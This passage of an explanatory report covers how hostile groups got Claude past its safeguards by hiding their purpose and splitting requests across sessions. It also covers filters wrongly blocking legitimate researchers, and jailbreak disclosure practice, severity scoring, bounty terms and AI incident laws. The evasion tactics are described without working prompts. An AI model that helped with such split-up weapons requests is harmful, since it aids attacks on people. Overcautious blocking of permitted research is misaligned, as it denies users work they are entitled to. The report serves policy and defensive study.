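Other parts of the same Anthropic document do describe people getting past the model's safeguards. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group hid the software's purpose and split the work across sessions, and Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of its requests. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to work out why. In an Iranian malware campaign, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests but refused less consistently when the user broke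 the work into smaller pieces.

### Whether anyone can check Anthropic's account

Anthropic did not name the countries or institutions and withheld most of the scientific details, because identifying the scientists could expose them to harm. As a result, outsiders have almost no way to check its account. The National (2026) quotes an X user who complained that the media repeat Anthropic's unverifiable claims without asking meaningful questions. Anthropic shared its findings on the chikungunya platform with government authorities and the other AI companies affected, which may be able to confirm parts of that case.

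News coverage made the cases sound more clear-cut than Anthropic had. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* opens with "several potential plots", but later explains that the company couldn't tell whether the research was legitimate. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the newspaper, "It's an incredibly nuanced situation." "Blocked" in the headline fits the first chikungunya request much better than the orthopoxvirus and toxin work, which mostly went ahead until Anthropic banned the accounts.

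Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, quote Anthropic's more cautious conclusion. Anthropic regards the cases as evidence that institutions linked to hostile states routinely evade its access controls to do research with both peaceful and military uses, but not as evidence that Claude is helping to create an imminent biological threat.

Anthropic argues that developers should therefore verify who their users are and keep enough data to detect misuse. The company has an interest in this conclusion because it already runs a verification programme for life scientists. The orthopoxvirus case still supports it, since a filter could not have determined from the text of that request whether to trust the sender.

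### When safeguards stop legitimate work

Filters that can't identify trustworthy users will block some of them. Claude's restrictions reportedly hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) during a hantavirus outbreak. This account is unconfirmed but plausible, because researchers in an outbreak routinely ask how a virus spreads or evades treatment, and biology filters are designed to catch such questions. Anthropic could vet a public health agency in advance so its staff don't have to apply for access during an emergency.

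Members of the public have complained about similar blocks. In May 2026, pell started an online discussion, *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, about a notice that offered to continue the chat with Sonnet 4. One commenter objected that researchers openly discuss vaccine design in published papers. These anonymous posts about a single notice are weak evidence. But Sonnet 4, which gave a curious member of the public a worse answer, is also one of the two models that the bird-flu researcher used. It helped that researcher, who was working on a potential pandemic virus, for weeks.

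The Decoder reports that OpenAI executives told staff the models shouldn't say "no" too often, because refusals could get in the way of health researchers. This may help explain why some people who asked ChatGPT about poisons got answers.

Users can most easily notice wrongful blocks when the company tells them about the block. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Fable 5's biology and cybersecurity restrictions showed a notice when they switched the user to a weaker model. Another restriction on Fable 5 reduced the quality of answers without a notice. A user wrongly affected by that restriction would probably think the model had done badly, and would have no reason to complain.

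### Why these reports can't give a rate

One authentic transcript can disprove a claim that a model never gives dangerous answers. It can't show how often the model gives them, because that depends on how many times people tried. Suppose a scientist gives a reporter ten alarming conversations. The reporter can't tell from the transcripts alone whether the scientist had 50 conversations in total, in which case one in five went wrong, or 5,000, in which case one in 500 did.

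The Wall Street Journal's figure of "hundreds" has this problem on a larger scale. To use invented numbers, if 500 people out of 500 million users asked about weapons, that would be one user in a million, and fewer still would have received a detailed guide. The count of people who asked is also uncertain, because OpenAI can't count requests it failed to detect, and those it did detect will include some from people who were only curious.

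Tests with a fixed set of questions can produce a failure rate for each model because the testers count refusals as well as failures. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point published an account of one such test, a pilot by Tech Against Terrorism that graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, or about 90 per model. Each prompt was a single question with no follow-up and no jailbreak. A failure rate from this kind of test applies only to the questions tested, and people who misuse chatbots may ask different ones.

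Journalists have good reason to choose the most striking examples, since a chatbot's refusal isn't very newsworthy. This makes failures look more common than they are, but not necessarily more severe, because Esvelt withheld the conversations he considered most dangerous.

Security companies have a commercial interest in what they publish. A successful attack on a well-known model advertises Mindgard's services, and a week of failed attempts probably wouldn't have interested the BBC. The Kimi result can still be correct, but readers could learn very little from a collection of such announcements about how many models had resisted the same companies' attacks.

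Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for misuse. This search is more informative than the five selected cases, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 35 efforts were worrying or how much other biology research it was hosting at the time.

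How a developer finds misuse also affects which users appear in its reports. All five biology cases involved people who had evaded regional restrictions or disguised their identity, which gave investigators something to look for besides the science. A researcher with an ordinary account in a permitted country could have sent the same orthopoxvirus request without attracting attention. Someone running a downloaded copy of Kimi K2.6 on their own computer would leave no record with Moonshot.

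## How a discovered attack is reported

Someone who finds a flaw in ordinary software usually tells the company privately, waits a few months for a fix, and then publishes. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure. When a flaw affects several companies, a neutral body can pass the report on and set a common publication date. The best-known of these bodies, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, has done so since 1988.

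In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave argue that jailbreaks need a similar system and mostly don't have one. Barton-Cooper is the researcher who tested one template on 23 models, and Gleave runs FAR.AI.

### Why software disclosure fits badly

A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on its competitors' models too. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, say that a responsible researcher might want to warn a dozen organisations about a single flaw, and that filling in all their forms could take a day or more. Coordinators such as the CERT Coordination Center can help, but many researchers don't know that they exist. The center's public notice *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) covers two attacks that each affected several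 AI services.

Jailbreaks are also harder to fix reliably than software bugs, which a programmer can often remove by correcting the faulty code. Blocking a jailbreak may stop only its current wording. Timm and colleagues rewrote public techniques before testing them because they expected companies to have patched the exact published prompts but not the underlying methods. One reason Google gives for not handling jailbreaks through a disclosure programme is that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

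Reporting a jailbreak is also difficult because the proof can itself be hazardous. The obvious proof of a weapons jailbreak is an answer containing weapons information, and emailing that answer creates another copy. By contrast, a researcher can often demonstrate a software flaw harmlessly, for instance by making the target computer open its calculator.

Companies also lack a common way to decide which reports are urgent. When Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 available again after a suspension in 2026, it noted that no agreed framework existed for describing how severe a jailbreak is. It published a draft scale for hacking, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale runs from 0 to 4, with each level several times as serious as the one below. The score depends on four things:

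- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily someone else could find it

A company may raise the resulting level but not lower it. If the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing new, the level is 0 regardless of the other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover Log4Shell just before then would have been severe, but it would now score 0 because every security scanner detects the flaw.

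A similar scale for biology would need specialists to judge what an answer adds to public sources, which has proved difficult even in laboratory trials. The draft also gives a jailbreak the full score for discoverability once it is public, but none if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. A researcher who responsibly keeps a finding confidential therefore lowers its score, and a slow company could use the low score to justify a delay.

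### From discovery to publication

Jailbreak researchers have no standard procedure, but software policies and recent practice suggest a sensible order:

1. Stop collecting harmful answers once the failure is clear. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* tells people who test its computer systems to exploit a flaw no further than they need to prove it. This is harder with a universal jailbreak, because showing that it is universal takes dozens of answers. One compromise is to have software score each answer and keep only the scores, plus a small sample for checking the grader.
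2. Secure the attack text, the sample and the logs. They should be encrypted and kept out of shared folders and public code. Barton-Cooper had planned to publish the code of a research tool before he realised that he could turn one of its prompts into a jailbreak within a few hours.
3. Notify each affected developer separately. The report should contain enough detail to reproduce the attack, but it can usually leave out the harmful answers, since the developer can generate them on its own systems.
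4. Agree a publication date. If several companies are affected, they need the same date, because the first announcement may expose the others. Mindgard's warning to Moonshot about Kimi came about nine weeks before the BBC's story.
5. Retest after the fix, using new wordings as well as the original one.
6. Publish a redacted account that gives the results and the general class of attack, without the working text.

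The fourth step fails if a company never replies. A researcher can still give the company a deadline, but a report published on that date may describe a flaw that nobody has fixed.

### What the report should state

A developer can't reproduce a success rate without knowing how the researcher measured it. In this invented example, a researcher has found a template that gets a fictional model to reveal recipes for moonberry cake:

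| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and version | BakerBot 3.2 |
| Access | Ordinary paid account, through the API |
| Settings | Reasoning off, no system prompt, default randomness |
| Questions and tries | 40 questions, three tries each |
| Success threshold | An answer counts if it gives quantities and the order of mixing. The attack is universal if it succeeds on 75% of questions |
| Grader | A language model. A baker checked 30 of its decisions and disagreed with two |
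| Result with no attack | 1 of 40 questions |
| Result with the attack | 33 of 40 questions at least once, and 71 of 120 tries |
| Date of test | March 4 |
| Retest on April 20 | Original wording: 2 of 40 questions. New wording: 26 of 40 |

The number of tries matters because the success rate depends on whether it is counted by question or by try. The attack succeeded on 82.5% of the questions but only 59% of the tries, so it counts as universal by the first measure but not by the second. The retest suggests that the company blocked little beyond the original wording.

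The date matters because a company can change its filters without renaming the model, as Anthropic did when it narrowed Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026. Whether the attack was run through the company's app or its API also matters, because the two may have different filters.

Settings can also affect a comparison between models. Timm and colleagues ran Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 at their highest reasoning level throughout, but first screened Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium level. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so the difference should have disadvantaged Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the researchers state the settings, readers can see that the choice doesn't explain why those two models did best.

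### One template and many companies

Barton-Cooper built his template in September 2025. Within about three days, he found that it worked on three of the four leading models he tried, and he began contacting developers that month.

OpenAI and Anthropic have the most formal reporting routes, but their bounties for weapons jailbreaks accept only approved applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) forbids participants to disclose any jailbreak outside the programme without Anthropic's consent, even after a fix. OpenAI's terms are similarly broad. Neither agreement clearly allows a participant to report the same attack to another company, so someone who submits a jailbreak that works on several companies' models might break the agreement by warning the others.

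For ordinary software flaws, by contrast, Anthropic's disclosure policy asks researchers to send a separate report to every affected company. Anthropic repeated in the May 2026 terms of its software bounty that it would never try to restrict such reports. Both documents exclude jailbreaks, although jailbreaks are especially likely to affect several companies.

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, excludes model problems from its bounty and directs people to an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent that address a report with screenshots, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Since Grok 4.5 later resisted the template, SpaceXAI may have acted on his report without telling him.

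He also approached people he knew at AI companies, which most outsiders can't do. By the time he published his results in 2026, some developers had fixed the flaw and others had released new models without addressing it. He didn't say which developers were which. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released after he had started reporting the problem, was still partly vulnerable. It isn't clear whether his report had reached the right people at Google.

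Barton-Cooper withheld the template and published only its general ingredients. Safety institutes and affected companies can request a fuller version. He saw having to make these decisions alone as further evidence that the reporting system was inadequate.

Fire and Rokach, who also found a universal jailbreak, had similar trouble when they reported it to several leading developers. According to Futurism, some never answered, and others replied that their bounty programmes didn't cover jailbreaks. FAR.AI has better contacts and does get replies, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that developers dispute how severe its findings are, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act.

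### Reporting channels and safe harbour

The main routes for reporting a weapons jailbreak in 2026 were:

| Company | Route | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Private biology bounty | Non-disclosure agreement that covers even fixed flaws |
| Anthropic | Public form for universal biology jailbreaks, and email for other jailbreaks | No clear legal protection |
| OpenAI | Private biology bounty | Broad non-disclosure agreement |
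| OpenAI | Public safety bounty | Excludes most jailbreaks, with case-by-case exceptions |
| Google | Feedback button, or a form for reporting unlawful content | No way to describe the attack method |
| SpaceXAI | Email | No promise of a reply beyond the automated one |
| Meta | No dedicated route | Jailbreaks excluded from its disclosure programme |

Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) links to a form where anyone can submit a universal jailbreak that reveals information about biological threats. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore slightly overstate the problem for biology when they write that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere to safely disclose a CBRN jailbreak directly to developers. The form is only a partial solution, because the page contains no promise of a reply, a deadline for a fix or protection from legal action.

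It is unclear whether OpenAI's public bounty covers a universal weapons jailbreak. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks that produce only rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine, but it may reward a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a clear, specific fix. A universal weapons jailbreak could lead directly to user harm but lack such a fix, since the company may need to retrain a filter instead of correcting one fault.

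Jailbreak researchers need legal protection as well as somewhere to send their reports, because asking a model for weapons information normally breaks the company's usage policy. A company can provide this protection through a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules.

Anthropic offers a safe harbour to people who look for software flaws in good faith, and promises to acknowledge their reports within three business days. The same policy excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". Anthropic uses it to invite emails about jailbreaks, but people who send them may not be protected. Anthropic also decides for itself whether a researcher acted in good faith. Participants in its private bounty get explicit permission to attack a version of the model provided to them, but they have to accept confidentiality terms.

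Anthropic's newer programme, for jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking, is much more open. It doesn't pay for findings, but anyone can submit one without signing a non-disclosure agreement, report it to other affected companies and publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic created the programme because of outside pressure, after the US government reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 over an alleged hacking jailbreak. Another explanation is that security professionals already expect to publish their findings, and defenders can use them to repair software. The public has less to gain from detailed weapons information, though that doesn't justify hiding the fact that a jailbreak existed once it has been fixed.

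Fear of lawsuits may also discourage companies from responding to reports. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer might avoid documenting its models' risks because the records could help someone prove negligence. This gives a company a motive to ignore an emailed report, though there is no direct evidence that this is why xAI did not respond.

### Whether the law requires a report

A developer that learns of a working jailbreak generally doesn't have to report it to a government. The main laws require reports of incidents, and they define an incident mostly by the harm it causes.

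California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The definition includes harm from a catastrophic risk, such as a model giving expert-level help with a weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. It also includes some incidents involving stolen weights, loss of control or a model that deceives its developer. Members of the public can report incidents to the same office, but the same definition applies, so a researcher's demonstration that a jailbreak works does not qualify.

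SB 53 also excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form. Companies have already defended worrying answers from their models by saying the information was public, and under SB 53 that argument could have legal force.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version that legislators passed in 2025 defined reportable incidents to include a critical failure of a model's technical controls if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. A universal weapons jailbreak might have qualified even if nobody had misused it. The amended law sets a 72-hour reporting deadline but largely follows California's narrower definition, so a demonstration alone probably won't trigger a report.

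The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident must lead, directly or indirectly, to a harm such as a death, serious damage to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure. A researcher's demonstration of an attack does not meet this requirement. But the provider also has a separate duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, which it could hardly do properly while ignoring a known way around its safeguards.

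The EU's voluntary code of practice for these providers also contains a form of safe harbour. Companies that sign it agree not to retaliate against independent evaluators who follow certain rules, and they normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. This protects evaluators who receive access under the code, a much smaller group than everyone who might find a jailbreak.

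### Proposals for a shared system

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose changes that developers could make immediately. Non-disclosure agreements would still cover full prompts and harmful answers, but researchers could describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed the flaw or an agreed period had passed. Researchers could also warn governments and other affected companies. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, questions why anyone would sign such an agreement just to tell an organisation what is wrong with it.

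Developers would also publish the criteria they use to grade jailbreaks, because a company that grades them privately has an incentive to understate their severity. Ideally, an independent expert would hear appeals. If a company overruled the expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision and include it in published statistics. Reporting channels would stay open all year and cover both CBRN weapons and hacking. Companies would share jailbreak data regularly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that has already arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members.

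In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC. A researcher would submit a jailbreak once. The clearinghouse would grade it, tell every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and set a deadline for fixes. After that, the researcher could publish and collect a reward funded by the companies. The clearinghouse would also publish how often each model had failed and how long its developer had taken to respond.

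Part of this system exists as a prototype called FLARE-AI, which Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre announced in July 2026. Users answer six required questions and up to 30 in total, and the tool then prepares one report for developers, coordinators and incident databases. At launch, it could send reports directly to only a few organisations.

A clearinghouse would hold working attacks on many companies' models, so a theft from it could do more damage than a theft from one developer. It would also need a firm deadline, or the slowest company could delay publication for everyone. CERT/CC faces both problems with ordinary software, since it has to protect details of unpatched flaws and manage slow companies. Open-weight models are a harder case, because their developers can't fix copies people have already downloaded, however long the embargo.

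### Redaction and naming vulnerable models

FAR.AI already follows some of these practices. Before publishing its leaderboard study, it sent frontier companies an unredacted version so they could correct errors and improve their safeguards. The public version names the models and describes the general classes of attack but withholds working prompts. One of its charts labels techniques by number, so readers can see how much they differ in effectiveness without learning which work best.

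Government bodies, AI safety institutes, frontier developers and "established security researchers" can request the unredacted version by giving their name, organisation and intended use. This lets someone outside FAR.AI check the evidence. The restriction may exclude capable newcomers, but giving the prompts to anyone who filled in a form would defeat the purpose of redacting them.

Researchers who redact an attack still have to decide whether to name the models that failed. Timm and colleagues hope that public comparisons will make companies compete on security. Naming models also helps customers choose a safer product, and a company may find a bad ranking harder to ignore than an email. But a ranking also shows attackers which models to try first. Barton-Cooper acknowledged this trade-off when he published his results for individual models.

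Naming the vulnerable model probably adds only modest danger if the attack itself stays private. An attacker can find weak models by trying several, and people already share techniques on public forums. The name could still help someone who would otherwise give up after failing to break a well-protected model.

FAR.AI tested Grok 4.5 in the week of July 13, 2026 and announced its results on July 29, which gave SpaceXAI at most 16 days to act on them. Software researchers commonly allow months. Sixteen days is very little time to build and test a new filter, although FAR.AI can reply that it withheld the prompts and that the necessary defences were already public.

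There is little evidence so far that naming companies makes them improve. Grok's improvement in biology came before the leaderboard appeared, so the ranking can't have caused it. Testing the same companies' next models would show whether those models were harder to break, though it would be hard to tell how much of any change was due to the publicity.
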